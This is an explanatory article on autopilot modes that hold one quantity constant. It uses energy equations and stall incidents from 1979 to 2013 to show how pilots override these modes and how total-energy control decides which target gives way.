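# Autopilot modes that hold one quantity constant, and how operators override them

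## What an autopilot mode holds constant and what it lets vary

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls in place of the pilot. The pilot selects a mode, which determines which quantity the autopilot holds steady and which control it moves to do so. The pilot also sets a target value for that quantity, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet or a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. Quantities that no mode is holding vary with the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the engines' power. This is harmless on most flights, but it becomes a problem when the engines cannot produce enough power to sustain the target. The autopilot can often still meet the target for several minutes, but only by letting the airspeed fall.

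### The feedback loop

Altitude hold is the easiest mode to explain. A sensor measures the outside air pressure, which falls with height, and a computer converts the pressure into an altitude. The computer subtracts this altitude from the target to get the error. If the aircraft has sunk 50 feet below the target, the error is +50 feet, and the computer sends a command to raise the nose. A servo, an electric device that turns commands into movement, then deflects the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. As the aircraft climbs, the error shrinks and the nose comes back down. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop and the part that acts on the aircraft (here the elevator with its servo) the actuator.

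A bare version of the loop looks like this:

pitch command = k₁ × (target altitude − measured altitude) − k₂ × climb rate

The designer chooses the constants k₁ and k₂. The first term corrects the error, and the second keeps the aircraft from overshooting the target. Real autopilots have more terms, but a plain altitude hold has none for airspeed. If an engine loses power in level flight, the aircraft begins to sink and the error turns positive. The autopilot then raises the nose, and the altitude returns to its target. The altimeter reads correctly throughout, but the aircraft slows down.

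An autopilot loop that holds altitude while the airspeed falls moves the wing steadily towards a stall. The wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, which is not the same as the angle of the nose above the horizon. Lift grows with the angle of attack and with the square of the airspeed. An aircraft that loses a fifth of its speed would lose 36 per cent of its lift at an unchanged angle, so it needs a larger angle to stay level. Beyond a critical angle, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing and lift drops sharply, which is a stall.

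Pitch trim adjusts the tail so that the pilot or servo doesn't have to apply a steady force to hold the nose in position. Most autopilots trim automatically, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Automated Flight Control*. During a slow loss of speed, the trim therefore gradually moves nose-up as well. A flight director displays the same steering commands for a pilot flying by hand, usually as bars on the attitude indicator, and the pilot keeps the aircraft symbol on the bars. A pilot who follows the bars in altitude hold will lose airspeed just as the autopilot would.

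### Two actuators, two quantities

An aeroplane has two main actuators in the vertical plane, the elevator and engine thrust. (Pilots also use flaps and speedbrakes to add lift or drag, but not for continuous control.) Each actuator can serve one control loop at a time, so the system can hold only two of three quantities: thrust, airspeed and climb rate. Fixing two determines the third. Altitude is not a separate quantity here, because holding an altitude means holding the climb rate at zero.

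The elevator can control pitch, airspeed, vertical speed, altitude or a flight path, while the thrust levers hold either a given thrust or a given airspeed (Airbus, 2022). Airspeed is thus the one quantity that either can hold, but they cannot both hold it at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Incident Report, Aeromexico DC-10-30, XA-DUH, over Luxembourg, Europe, November 11, 1979*, about an airliner that stalled in a climb, describes a system in which the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, could hold airspeed while the autopilot pitched for something else, or the autopilot could pitch for airspeed while thrust stayed at a set level. The design prevented pilots from selecting both. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), calls for the same exclusion on airliners generally, because if the elevator and thrust levers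 were both correcting the same speed error, neither would be left to hold the flight path.

The count of two assumes that neither actuator has reached its limit. An autothrottle already commanding the maximum permitted thrust cannot add more when airspeed falls. Thrust is then constant, whatever the mode display shows, and the elevator is still holding its own quantity, so airspeed is free to vary even though nobody has changed a mode.

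### The energy equation

The aircraft's energy determines how quickly the speed then falls. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* defines this energy as the sum of the energy of height, mgh, and the energy of motion, ½mV². Dividing by the weight mg gives h + V²/2g, a height that pilots call energy height. It is the altitude the aircraft would reach if it converted all its speed into height. An aircraft at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has an energy height of about 6,500 feet, and so does one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots.

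Engines add energy and drag removes it. The net rate at which energy height changes must equal the rate of change of its two parts:

(T − D)V/W = climb rate + (V/g) × acceleration

- T is thrust and D is drag, both in newtons.
- V is true airspeed, the speed relative to the surrounding air, in metres per second.
- W is the weight in newtons, equal to the mass m times g.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².
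- Climb rate is the rate of change of the altitude h, in metres per second.
- Acceleration is the rate of change of V, in metres per second squared.

The factor V/g comes from differentiating V²/2g. The equation treats the weight as constant and the air as still, which is good enough over a few minutes. Its left side is the spare power per unit of weight, which the FAA handbook calls specific excess power. It has units of metres per second because it equals the climb rate that the aircraft could sustain at constant speed. The handbook says that the throttle changes the left side and the elevator divides the result between height and speed. This replaces the older rule of thumb that one control is for altitude and the other for airspeed.

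For example, an airliner at 200 m/s might have enough spare power to sustain a climb of 4 m/s while its vertical speed mode holds 6 m/s (about 1,200 feet per minute). The equation becomes 4 = 6 + (200/9.81) × acceleration, so the acceleration is −2 × 9.81/200, or about −0.098 m/s². The airliner loses roughly 11 knots of true airspeed each minute, which is slow enough that a crew busy with something else may not notice.

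The same 4 m/s of spare power has different effects under other modes. If the autopilot holds the airspeed, the aircraft climbs at 4 m/s. If it holds the altitude at the same thrust, all the spare power goes into accelerating the aircraft, by about 23 knots a minute.

In a descent, the opposite problem is that the aircraft can gain too much speed. If the engines are at idle and give almost no thrust, and drag is 6 per cent of the weight, the left side is −12 m/s, so the aircraft can descend at 12 m/s without changing speed. If a mode holds a descent of 15 m/s, about 3,000 feet per minute, the aircraft gains about 17 knots a minute. Drag grows as the aircraft accelerates and will eventually stop the gain, but the aircraft may exceed its maximum operating speed first.

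### Why the loss of speed accelerates

In a climb, drag may not help at all. It has two main parts. One comes from pushing the airframe through the air and grows with the square of the speed. The other comes from making lift, and it shrinks with the square of the speed, because a slow wing has to meet the air at a larger angle and so leaves a stronger wake. Total drag at a constant weight is roughly

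D = aV² + b/V²

where a and b depend on the aircraft, its weight and the density of the air. This has a minimum at the speed where the two parts are equal. Drag is about 10 per cent above the minimum at a speed 20 per cent lower, and about 27 per cent above it at a speed 30 per cent lower.

If an aircraft starts well above its minimum-drag speed, its drag falls as it slows. Its spare power, (T − D) × V, may then rise, and the speed may settle at a new value where the engines can support the climb. Below the minimum-drag speed, drag rises as the aircraft slows. If thrust stays the same, spare power then shrinks because both T − D and V decrease.

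If the minimum-drag speed in the example is 200 m/s, drag at that speed is 6 per cent of the weight, and thrust is fixed at 8 per cent, the aircraft has the 4 m/s of spare power assumed above. It takes a little under five minutes to slow to 160 m/s. By then its spare power is about 2.2 m/s and its speed is falling by 27 knots a minute, well over twice the initial rate. These figures are idealised and probably optimistic, since a jet engine's maximum thrust falls with altitude and this aircraft has been climbing.

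Spare power at full throttle can eventually fall to zero or below. The aircraft can then neither climb at constant speed nor accelerate in level flight. If spare power is negative at full throttle, the pilot's only recourse, according to the FAA handbook, is to lower the nose and trade height for speed, which requires enough room below the aircraft.

### What each common mode leaves free

| Mode | What it holds | What it moves | What it leaves free |
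|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Rate of climb or descent | Elevator | Airspeed, unless the autothrottle is holding it |
| Altitude hold | Altitude | Elevator | Airspeed, unless the autothrottle is holding it |
| Airspeed hold | Airspeed | Elevator | Climb rate |
| Autothrottle, speed mode | Airspeed | Thrust levers | Thrust, up to its limit |
| Autothrottle, thrust mode | Thrust | Thrust levers | Airspeed or climb rate, whichever the elevator is not holding |

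The rows only make sense in pairs. For a long climb, the normal pair on the DC-10 was airspeed hold with the autothrottle in thrust mode. NTSB investigators wrote that this produces a climb rate that starts high and decreases as the engines lose thrust in thinner air. Because the pair lets climb rate vary, the aircraft climbs more slowly if the engines weaken, which the crew can usually accept.

Vertical speed mode with fixed thrust does not protect against a stall. The FAA warns that the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall if the pilot commands a climb rate the engines can't support. Adding the autothrottle in speed mode prevents this only while there is thrust in reserve.

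Pilots still have good reasons to hold a climb rate. Air traffic controllers sometimes ask for one, and a gentle rate near the end of a climb avoids setting off collision alarms in aircraft just above. The case for holding altitude is even stronger, because an aircraft that leaves its assigned altitude to maintain its airspeed may fly into the path of other traffic. Designers have to decide which target the system should give up when it cannot meet both, and keeping airspeed is not necessarily the right choice in every phase of flight.

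### Ways to intervene

Here, an override means any pilot action that prevails over the autopilot. The FAA circular's definition is narrower and covers only cases where the pilot opposes or alters what the system is doing without first disengaging it. The wider definition covers four kinds of action, which affect the slowing airliner in the example differently.

The mildest override is to change the target. At 200 m/s, lowering the selected climb rate from 6 m/s to 4 m/s stops the loss of speed, and lowering it to 2 m/s regains about 11 knots a minute. Delay makes recovery harder. At 160 m/s, the spare power supports a climb of only 2.2 m/s, so the aircraft still loses speed with a target of 4 m/s.

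Changing the mode changes which quantity can vary. Selecting altitude hold at 160 m/s would level the aircraft off and let it gain about 16 knots a minute. Airspeed hold, in its basic form, keeps whatever airspeed the aircraft had when the pilot pressed the button, so a pilot who presses it late will hold the low speed. To recover, the pilot needs a version that accepts a selected speed, and has to select a higher one.

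A pilot can also push or pull on the controls with the autopilot still engaged, and what happens next depends on the aircraft. Many autopilots disconnect under a firm enough force. The FAA describes other arrangements:

- With a supervisory override, the pilot overpowers the servos, and on release the autopilot takes over again in the same modes as before.
- With touch control steering, a button on the control wheel uncouples the servos for as long as the pilot holds it down.
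- With control wheel steering, the pilot's movements of the wheel pass through the autopilot's own servos.

The FAA notes that in altitude hold, steady pressure on the pitch control will cause the autopilot to trim against the pilot. The other ways of overriding the autopilot don't have this hazard.

Disconnecting an automatic system stops its feedback control altogether. Airliners have separate disconnect buttons for the autopilot, on each control wheel, and the autothrottle, on the thrust levers. A pilot who disconnects only the autopilot regains control of the elevator, with the trim where the autopilot left it, while the autothrottle continues in its current mode.

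The controller may also stop holding its quantity without any action by the pilot. It can disconnect itself with a warning, or it can make a reversion, a change of mode that the crew did not request. Speed protection works this way and is meant to keep the autopilot or autothrottle from taking the aircraft to an unsafe speed. Aircraft with electronic flight controls may also have envelope protection, a set of limits in the control software that apply even in manual flight. Some reversions have purposes other than safety. On the DC-10, choosing a speed on the autothrottle made the autopilot switch from airspeed hold to vertical speed mode, because the two systems could not both hold the airspeed.

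## Stalls and upsets with climb rate or altitude held, 1979 to 2013

On the night of 11 November 1979, Aeromexico Flight 945 lost speed in the way calculated above for an imaginary airliner. The three-engined McDonnell Douglas DC-10, with 311 people on board, was climbing away from Frankfurt with its autopilot holding a climb rate. It slowed until it stalled over Luxembourg, then fell about 11,000 feet before the crew regained control. At least four more crews lost control in similar ways by the end of 2013. Three were climbing, and one, flying a Boeing 747, was holding altitude. Investigators put most of the blame on the pilots, but their reports also contain a good deal of evidence about how the autopilots turned ordinary lapses of attention into emergencies.

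### Aeromexico 945, 1979

The DC-10 had taken off at its maximum weight, bound for Mexico City with a fuel stop in Miami. Its captain had 18,800 flight hours, about 2,800 of them on DC-10s. By the crew's account, he flew by hand to 10,000 feet while the autothrottle held the engines at their climb limit. He then set 320 knots on the autothrottle panel and engaged the autopilot in airspeed hold. The autopilot disengaged at 14,000 feet, and he re-engaged it without choosing a vertical mode again.

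The flight recorder data that the NTSB analysed begin at 25,011 feet. Over the next 4 minutes 12 seconds, the aircraft climbed at a steady rate of about 1,200 feet per minute. Its indicated airspeed (the cockpit reading, which at altitude is well below true airspeed) fell from 318 to 226 knots, and its nose rose from 4.5 to 11 degrees above the horizon. All three engines were at the autothrottle's limit for several minutes of the climb.

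Near the end, the crew felt a vibration, blamed the No. 3 engine, on the right wing, and pulled it back to idle. The aircraft had already been losing about 18 knots a minute on average. It lost the next 21 knots in roughly 16 seconds while still climbing at the same rate, because the autopilot kept raising the nose with a third of the thrust gone. Idling the engine probably made the aircraft stall about a minute sooner.

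The NTSB report gives two sets of speeds for the aircraft at this weight and does not reconcile them. Its narrative puts the stall at 222 knots and the onset of buffet, the shaking that precedes a stall, at about 241. Its analysis puts them at 203 and 234 knots. The nose dropped at 226 knots, which fits a stall speed of 222 much better than 203. The aircraft later slowed to 176 knots, below both stall speeds, so it certainly stalled.

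The crew cut the engine at about 247 knots, slightly above both estimates of the buffet speed. The NTSB thought they had felt the beginning of the buffet, the stickshaker (a device that vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall), or both. Its inspectors found nothing wrong with the engine.

The aircraft stalled at 29,800 feet. For most of the next minute, the elevators and trim stayed nose-up, the wrong direction for a recovery, and at one point the aircraft was descending with its nose 17 degrees above the horizon. The captain extended the spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift and add drag, because he expected the aircraft to gain too much speed as the nose fell. The descent reached 15,000 feet per minute before the crew levelled off at 18,900 feet. They restarted the No. 3 engine, which ran normally, and flew on to Miami. They learned only there that the buffet had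 broken about four feet off the tip of each outboard elevator.

### How the DC-10 came to hold its climb rate

In airspeed hold, the climb rate would have shrunk as the air thinned. The steady 1,200 feet per minute therefore told investigators that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, although the crew remembered airspeed hold. The NTSB's explanation involves the knob that the captain used to set 320 knots. While the autothrottle was in thrust mode, a number in its speed window had no effect on the aircraft. Pulling the knob out engaged the autothrottle's speed mode, and the NTSB thought the captain may have done this, deliberately or not. The rest would have followed without any further action by the crew:

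1. The autothrottle stopped holding climb thrust and began to hold 320 knots.
2. The autopilot therefore reverted from airspeed hold to vertical speed mode.
3. The climb rate at that moment became the target. The vertical speed wheel on the autopilot panel followed the aircraft's actual climb rate whenever the autopilot was not holding a climb rate or an altitude, so it was already set to a rate that the aircraft could manage in the thicker air lower down.
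4. The autothrottle added thrust as the aircraft climbed, until it reached the limit. After that, neither system could hold the airspeed.

Re-engaging the autopilot at 14,000 feet would not have corrected an earlier reversion, because with the flight director on, the autopilot took up whatever mode the flight director was already in. The recorder data suggest that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode from about 16,000 feet upwards.

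The autothrottle had a form of stall protection, but it could not help Flight 945 because the throttles were already at their limit. In speed mode, the autothrottle would advance the throttles to keep the aircraft at its minimum manoeuvring speed if the pilot selected a lower one. According to the system description in the NTSB report, this function protected against a stall "at all times".

The account of the knob is a reconstruction, since nobody remembered pulling it. The evidence that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode is much stronger, because the climb profile fits no other mode the crew might plausibly have used.

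### The crew's part and the design's part

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to follow standard climb procedures and to monitor the instruments adequately. The evidence for this is strong. Aeromexico's procedures and the manufacturer's manual both called for airspeed hold in the climb. Displays above each pilot's main instruments showed the active modes, and the airspeed had been falling for four minutes. The NTSB also concluded that the crew did not thoroughly understand the system, and said it could not explain why the mode displays had not alerted them.

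The same report contains most of the evidence against the design. If the reconstruction is right, the autopilot was in vertical speed mode without the crew having chosen it. The autopilot had no limit on angle of attack, so it kept raising the nose until the aircraft stalled. The only artificial warning was the stickshaker, which the NTSB thought a distracted crew could misread, particularly with the autopilot flying. The NTSB called for a visual or audible warning, or both. Some airlines allowed vertical speed climbs on the DC-10 as long as the pilots watched the airspeed closely, so the mode was not obviously wrong for a climb.

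The statement of probable cause omits all of these points and seems too narrow. Inattention explains why nobody caught the loss of speed, but not why the aircraft was losing speed. An equally inattentive crew with the autopilot in airspeed hold would have ended up with a slow climb, and perhaps a query from air traffic control. Over many thousands of flights, some crews are bound to look away for four minutes. Even if the crew should have noticed, it is hard to defend a system in which the position of one knob determines whether they stall.

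### China Airlines 006, 1985

Altitude hold led to a different kind of upset on 19 February 1985. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP (a shortened, long-range 747) with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet some 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), a computer called the Performance Management System was holding the altitude through the autopilot and the speed through the throttles. In light turbulence, the computer reduced thrust and then restored it on three engines. The No. 4 engine, outboard on the right wing, stayed at low thrust and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

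Investigators traced the fault to a slightly worn fuel control, which supplied too little fuel for the engine to accelerate normally. The slow engine also came to supply most of the compressed air for the cabin, which slowed it further. The flight engineer should have closed the engine's air valve before trying to restore thrust, but did not. The captain then told him to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet.

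At that weight, the aircraft's long-range cruise altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, but the autopilot kept it at about 41,000, and the speed fell by roughly 15 knots a minute. The first officer noticed and told the captain. At 10:14:11 he asked air traffic control for a lower altitude, without mentioning the engine or declaring an emergency, and the controller told him to stand by. The clearance came 50 seconds later, too late to help.

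The autopilot was also keeping the aircraft on its track. With no thrust on the outer right side, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot used only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It turned the control wheel left from about 7 degrees to 20 and then, at 10:13:43, to its limit of 22.9 degrees. The falling speed weakened the correction, because the force from a deflected control surface varies with the square of the airspeed. The same deflection has about a fifth less effect at 225 knots than at 251. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right despite the full correction.

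After the speed had dropped below 240 knots, the captain first overrode the autopilot by changing its mode. He switched it out of the management system's control, so it held a pitch attitude instead of the altitude, and then turned a small wheel to lower the nose. This was the right response to the low airspeed, but it did not correct the roll. The speed was still falling, so he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster.

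Disconnecting the autopilot also removed the leftward correction it had built up, and he had applied no rudder to replace it. Judging by the recorder data, he probably disconnected it at about 10:14:50, when the control wheel began to return to centre. The bank had reached 64 degrees by then, although the first officer remembered it as slight.

The 747 rolled through almost a full turn and pitched to nearly 70 degrees nose-down, mostly in cloud. It lost over 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain and the first officer saw their attitude displays rotate and thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control only when he could see the horizon, and levelled off at about 9,500 feet. The recovery subjected the aircraft to as much as 5.1 g and tore large pieces from the tail, but only two people suffered serious injuries.

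Flight 945's autopilot slowed the aircraft to a stall, but Flight 006's ran out of roll control first. Flight 006 was still flying faster than 220 knots when the bank became severe, and the NTSB put its stall speed at about 155 knots. Holding altitude contributed by reducing the airspeed, which made the ailerons less effective.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Boeing's training manual told pilots in this situation to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect, retrim and re-engage the autopilot. The wheel's growing deflection was a visible sign that the rudder needed trimming. The report also reviews evidence that people are poor monitors of automation and need time to move from watching a system to controlling it. This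 evidence makes the captain's delay easier to understand, and is a reason not to rely on a pilot to notice when an autopilot is near its limits.

### Three more stalls in the climb

On 27 May 2005, a de Havilland Dash 8, a twin-engined turboprop, stalled after leaving St. John's in Newfoundland with 39 people on board. Its autopilot panel had separate buttons for holding airspeed and vertical speed, and each held the value at the moment the pilot pressed it. The captain meant to hold airspeed, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Stall and Loss of Control During Climb* concludes that he selected vertical speed by mistake. The recorded flight data support this, because the climb rate stayed at 1,190 feet per minute while the airspeed fell and the nose rose. They also rule out a pitch-holding mode, which would have kept the pitch fixed and let the climb rate fall.

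The mistake was hard to see at first because, while the engines had excess power, the airspeed stayed between 160 and 170 knots, close to what the crew expected from airspeed hold. It began to fall steadily only above 8,000 feet. The first officer was doing paperwork and noticed late. The captain tried the mildest override, turning the pitch wheel to lower the target, but as he turned it the stickshaker activated and the autopilot disengaged.

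The aircraft began to roll within a second. It stalled at about 103 knots, well above the stall speed of 94.5 knots in its manual, most likely because of ice on the wings. The crew had not switched on the de-icing boots, rubber strips that inflate to break ice off. The captain took the shaking for severe turbulence and held the control column back for about 22 seconds, and the aircraft lost 4,200 feet.

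The company that had trained both pilots on the Dash 8 warned against climbing in vertical speed mode. It also required one pilot to announce each mode and the other to confirm it. The airline's procedures contained neither instruction. After the incident, the airline added a requirement to announce and confirm modes engaged in the climb.

Another Dash 8 stalled on 5 September 2012, during an Era Aviation flight in Alaska with 15 people on board. The crew had levelled off at 10,000 feet and reduced power for the cruise, then decided to climb out of icing cloud. The captain did not increase the power. He believed he had selected airspeed hold, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, and the aircraft climbed at a steady 850 feet per minute while slowing from 170 to 103 knots. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the aircraft would probably not have climbed in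 airspeed hold at that power setting, which would have been an obvious sign that something was wrong. Instead, it climbed as the crew expected, and they were watching the ice. When the buffet began, they thought that ice was coming off the propellers unevenly.

On 31 December 2013, the pilot of a Cessna Citation CJ2+, a small business jet, was flying from Leeds to Majorca with one passenger. He deliberately chose vertical speed mode. He had stopped using the jet's flight level change mode for climbs because the nose kept moving up and down. That mode, the Flight Safety Foundation explains, adjusts pitch to maintain an airspeed that the pilot selects. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2015) found that none of the manuals supplied with the aircraft mentioned the danger of selecting a climb rate that the jet lacked the energy to sustain.

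He began with a target of 2,000 feet per minute and lowered it in steps as the jet climbed. In effect, he was doing by hand what flight level change mode would have done automatically, but he lowered the target too slowly. The manufacturer recommended 160 knots at 40,000 feet and 142 at 45,000. He was at 128 knots near 42,000 feet when he cut the target from 1,000 to 500 feet per minute. From experience he expected that to be enough, but the jet lost another 10 knots over the next 50 seconds. It was probably below its minimum-drag speed by then. He looked down at a tablet to check the winds, and the jet stalled at about 117 knots.

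The stall warning did not come in time. The fuselage vane that measured the angle of attack had stuck, probably because moisture had frozen inside its housing. Both the stickshaker and the low-speed markings on the airspeed display relied on this one vane. The red bar that marks an impending stall stood at about 100 knots. The AAIB calculated that it would have stood at 122 knots, above the jet's actual speed, if the vane had been at the angle that should trigger the stickshaker. Even a quick look at the display might have reassured the pilot. The jet rolled repeatedly and fell more than 15,000 feet in 46 seconds, and the pull-out permanently bent its wings. The pilot landed safely at Leeds.

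### When to hold a climb rate

The five crews had between about two and five and a half minutes in which to act:

| Flight | What the autopilot held | Indicated airspeed (knots) | Approximate time | Height lost (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeromexico 945, 1979 | Climb of 1,200 ft/min | 318 to 226 | 4 min 12 s | 11,000 |
| China Airlines 006, 1985 | Altitude near 41,000 ft | 251 to 225 | 1 min 50 s | 31,000 |
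| Dash 8, Newfoundland, 2005 | Climb of 1,190 ft/min | 170 to 104 | 5 min | 4,200 |
| Dash 8, Alaska, 2012 | Climb of 850 ft/min | 170 to 103 | 2 min 35 s | 5,200 |
| Citation, England, 2013 | Climb of 1,400 ft/min, reduced to 500 | 180 to 117 | 5 min 25 s | 15,700 |

These cases show that a trained crew may not intervene even when airspeed falls steadily for several minutes. That weakens the usual defence of vertical speed mode, that pilots can use it safely if they watch the speed. The cases can't show how often the mode leads to trouble. Investigators looked at these flights because they went wrong, and nobody counted the climbs in the same mode that ended normally. Most of the investigated flights also had another problem, such as ice, a failed engine or a stuck vane.

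Pilots still need the mode to meet air traffic control requests and to level off gently. It can also give a smoother ride than a mode that adjusts pitch to hold airspeed, which tends to move the nose in rough air because a gust changes the measured airspeed at once. That may be why the Citation hunted, but the AAIB did not establish the cause.

Vertical speed mode is the right choice when the pilot needs it only briefly and the selected rate is well below what the engines can sustain at a safe speed. The last thousand feet before levelling off usually meets both conditions. The mode is unsuitable for a long climb towards an aircraft's maximum altitude, because the sustainable rate keeps falling while the selected rate stays fixed. If thrust is at its limit and the airspeed is still falling, the selected rate is already too high.

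Era Aviation's manual had a similar rule before the Alaska stall. It allowed pilots to use vertical speed mode to set the initial pitch for a climb, but not for a sustained climb on autopilot, because nothing protected the airspeed. After the stall, the airline banned the mode in all climbs, set a minimum climb speed of 130 knots, and required the monitoring pilot to call out any loss of airspeed.

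The ban is the least convincing of these measures. The DC-10 crew and both Dash 8 crews thought they were in airspeed hold, and the Era pilots already knew that their manual advised against a vertical speed climb. A ban can't stop pilots from using a mode they don't know they have selected. Announcing and confirming each mode addresses that mistake more directly, and a required call for falling airspeed helps whatever is causing the drop. A ban, or even a clear warning in the manual, would have helped the Citation pilot more, because he had chosen the mode on purpose and did not know the risk.

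All these procedures depend on someone paying attention. An autopilot could instead stop holding its climb rate before the aircraft gets too slow, as US rules for new airliner designs called for from 2006. The Newfoundland Dash 8's autopilot did disconnect when the stickshaker operated, but because there was ice on the wings, the captain had about a second before the aircraft began to roll.

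## Control by total energy, and which target gives way first

In 1979, NASA began funding a Boeing project to run the elevator and the throttles from a single controller. The Boeing engineer A. A. Lambregts and his colleagues developed it into the Total Energy Control System (TECS). *NASA B737 Flight Test Results of the Total Energy Control System* (Bruce, 1987) lists the aims as reducing speed and altitude errors during manoeuvres and removing duplicated software. The designers also wanted protection in every mode against flying too slowly or too fast, so they had to specify which target the controller should give up when the engines reach their limit.

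### Two errors and two equations

With separate loops, neither the autopilot nor the autothrottle uses the other's error. After a loss of height, the autothrottle adds power only once the autopilot's correction has slowed the aircraft. When the autothrottle adds thrust to increase speed, the aircraft also climbs unless the elevator moves to hold the altitude.

TECS starts from the energy equation. Dividing it by the airspeed turns the climb rate into the flight-path angle γ, the angle between the aircraft's path and the horizontal:

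(T − D)/W = γ + a/g

Here a is the acceleration along the path and γ is in radians. The equation holds for shallow angles. It shows that the thrust an aircraft needs depends on the sum of γ and a/g, however the aircraft divides that sum between climbing and accelerating. Lambregts (1983), in *Functional Integration of Vertical Flight Path and Speed Control Using Energy Principles*, therefore used thrust to correct the total energy and the elevator to correct its distribution. In the version that NASA flew, the two commands were:

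thrust command = K₁S + K₂∫S dt, where S = γₑ + aₑ/g

elevator command = K₃B + K₄∫B dt, where B = aₑ/g − γₑ

- γₑ is the target flight-path angle minus the actual one.
- aₑ is the target acceleration minus the actual one. The target acceleration is larger the further the airspeed is below its own target.
- K₁ to K₄ are constants that the designer chooses.
- The integrals add up past errors, so the commands keep changing until the errors reach zero.
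- A positive elevator command lowers the nose.

Suppose the airliner is flying level at 200 m/s and its pilot asks for a climb of 6 m/s. The target angle is 6/200, or 0.03, and the acceleration error is zero. S is 0.03, so thrust has to rise by 3 per cent of the aircraft's weight. B is −0.03, so the nose goes up. If both loops respond at the same pace, the extra thrust arrives as the climb begins, which is why Boeing's engineers matched the engine and pitch responses.

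If the pilot asks for more speed and less height, the two errors in S largely cancel, and the elevator makes most of the change. In one of NASA's tests, the aircraft lost 600 feet and gained 20 knots while the throttles moved only half a degree.

When the elevator corrects both errors, a request for more speed in level flight also lowers the nose. Kapelius, Kienitz and Verhalen (2026), in *Design and Implementation of a TECS-based Longitudinal Autopilot Architecture*, simulated a twin-engined airliner with this kind of controller. A 25-knot speed increase pushed the aircraft off its flight path by more than the half degree that their design criteria allowed. A version that used the elevator only for the flight path did better.

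### When thrust reaches its limit

The airliner's drag is 6 per cent of its weight, so a steady climb of 6 m/s needs thrust equal to 9 per cent of its weight. Its engines can produce only 8 per cent. Engineers call it saturation when a controller commands more than the actuator can deliver. The sum of γ and a/g can't exceed 0.02, so the aircraft has to miss at least one target.

If the elevator equation is unchanged, the aircraft misses both targets. At first it splits the shortfall evenly, climbing at 5 m/s and losing a little under 6 knots a minute. As the airspeed drops further below its target, the controller commands more acceleration, which lowers the nose. The aircraft eventually settles into a 4 m/s climb at somewhat below the selected speed. Kapelius and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, with lasting errors in both speed and flight path, and objected that the pilot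 could no longer control which target had priority.

TECS avoids this by removing one of the two errors from the elevator equation:

- With speed priority, it removes γₑ. The elevator holds the airspeed, and the climb falls from 6 to 4 m/s.
- With path priority, or height priority when the target is an altitude, it removes aₑ. The climb stays at 6 m/s, and the speed decays by 11 knots a minute at first and faster later.

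The controller also limits the integral in the thrust equation. Otherwise the thrust command would keep growing while the engines could not respond, and the throttles would stay forward for too long after the demand fell.

NASA tested both kinds of priority on a modified Boeing 737 in September 1985, over five flights:

| Situation | Priority | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb at 200 knots, 10,000 ft | Speed | 15° | About 6°, with speed within about 2 knots |
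| Climb at 300 knots, high altitude | Speed | 2.5° | 0.5°, with speed held near 300 knots |
| Descent at 200 knots | Path | −5° | Speed rose to 215 knots |
| Steep climb from 200 knots | Path | Large pull on the controls | Speed fell until protection held it at about 178 knots |

In the first two tests, the aircraft kept its speed and climbed less steeply than commanded, as Flight 945 would have done in airspeed hold.

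In the steep climb, underspeed protection overrode the path priority, so the climb flattened even though the pilot kept pulling back. The protection, which worked in every mode, compared the measured angle of attack with the angle at 1.3 times the stall speed and took over the elevator when the aircraft got too close to a stall.

Speed priority needs one more rule for when a pilot selects a higher speed during a climb at full thrust. If the controller put all the available energy into accelerating, the aircraft might level off or even descend. NASA's version split the energy equally between climbing and accelerating. In one test, the climb rate doubled from about 35 to 70 feet per second once the aircraft reached its new speed. Under this rule, the 200 m/s airliner would climb at 2 m/s and gain 11 knots a minute. Kapelius and colleagues simulated putting 50 and 90 per cent of the energy into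 accelerating. With 90 per cent, the aircraft reached the selected speed sooner but climbed less steeply until then.

This depends on the controller having the correct thrust limit. At high altitude, the 737's throttles stopped at a lower setting than the limit in the TECS software. The controller did not detect the saturation, so it released neither target. The aircraft reached its new speed but strayed from its altitude by 65 to 100 feet, compared with less than 20 feet in normal speed changes. *Application of a More Integrated Total Energy Control System* (Degaspare and Kienitz, 2024) proposes computing the flight and engine control laws in one controller that accounts for what the engine can do, which could reduce this kind of mismatch.

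### Which target should give way

Lambregts usually gave airspeed priority. In the NASA aircraft, speed had priority in altitude hold, in climbs and descents at a selected angle, and in a go-around (an abandoned landing). Path had priority on the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway, and in a mode in which the pilot steered the flight path with the controls. Aircraft often intercept a glideslope with the engines at idle, and a temporary speed error usually matters less there than missing the beam. In an updated design that Lambregts published in 2013, the elevator similarly holds the path until thrust reaches its limit, and the controller then reverts to holding airspeed, except on the glideslope.

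Kapelius and colleagues left out this automatic switch. Their controller has speed priority in flight level change mode, and path priority in altitude hold, vertical speed and glideslope modes. It moves from path to speed only when the airspeed reaches a minimum or maximum. They give three reasons:

- Air traffic control often requires a particular vertical path, even at the expense of speed.
- Switching in the middle of a manoeuvre makes the software harder to design and certify.
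- A pilot who has selected a climb rate may not realise that the controller is now holding airspeed instead.

Kapelius and colleagues' concern about mode confusion is reasonable, but it also applies to their own design. With path priority, when thrust saturates, the controller stops holding the selected speed but the mode display stays the same. The pilot has to learn of a change either way. They accept this and call a clear warning of saturation essential.

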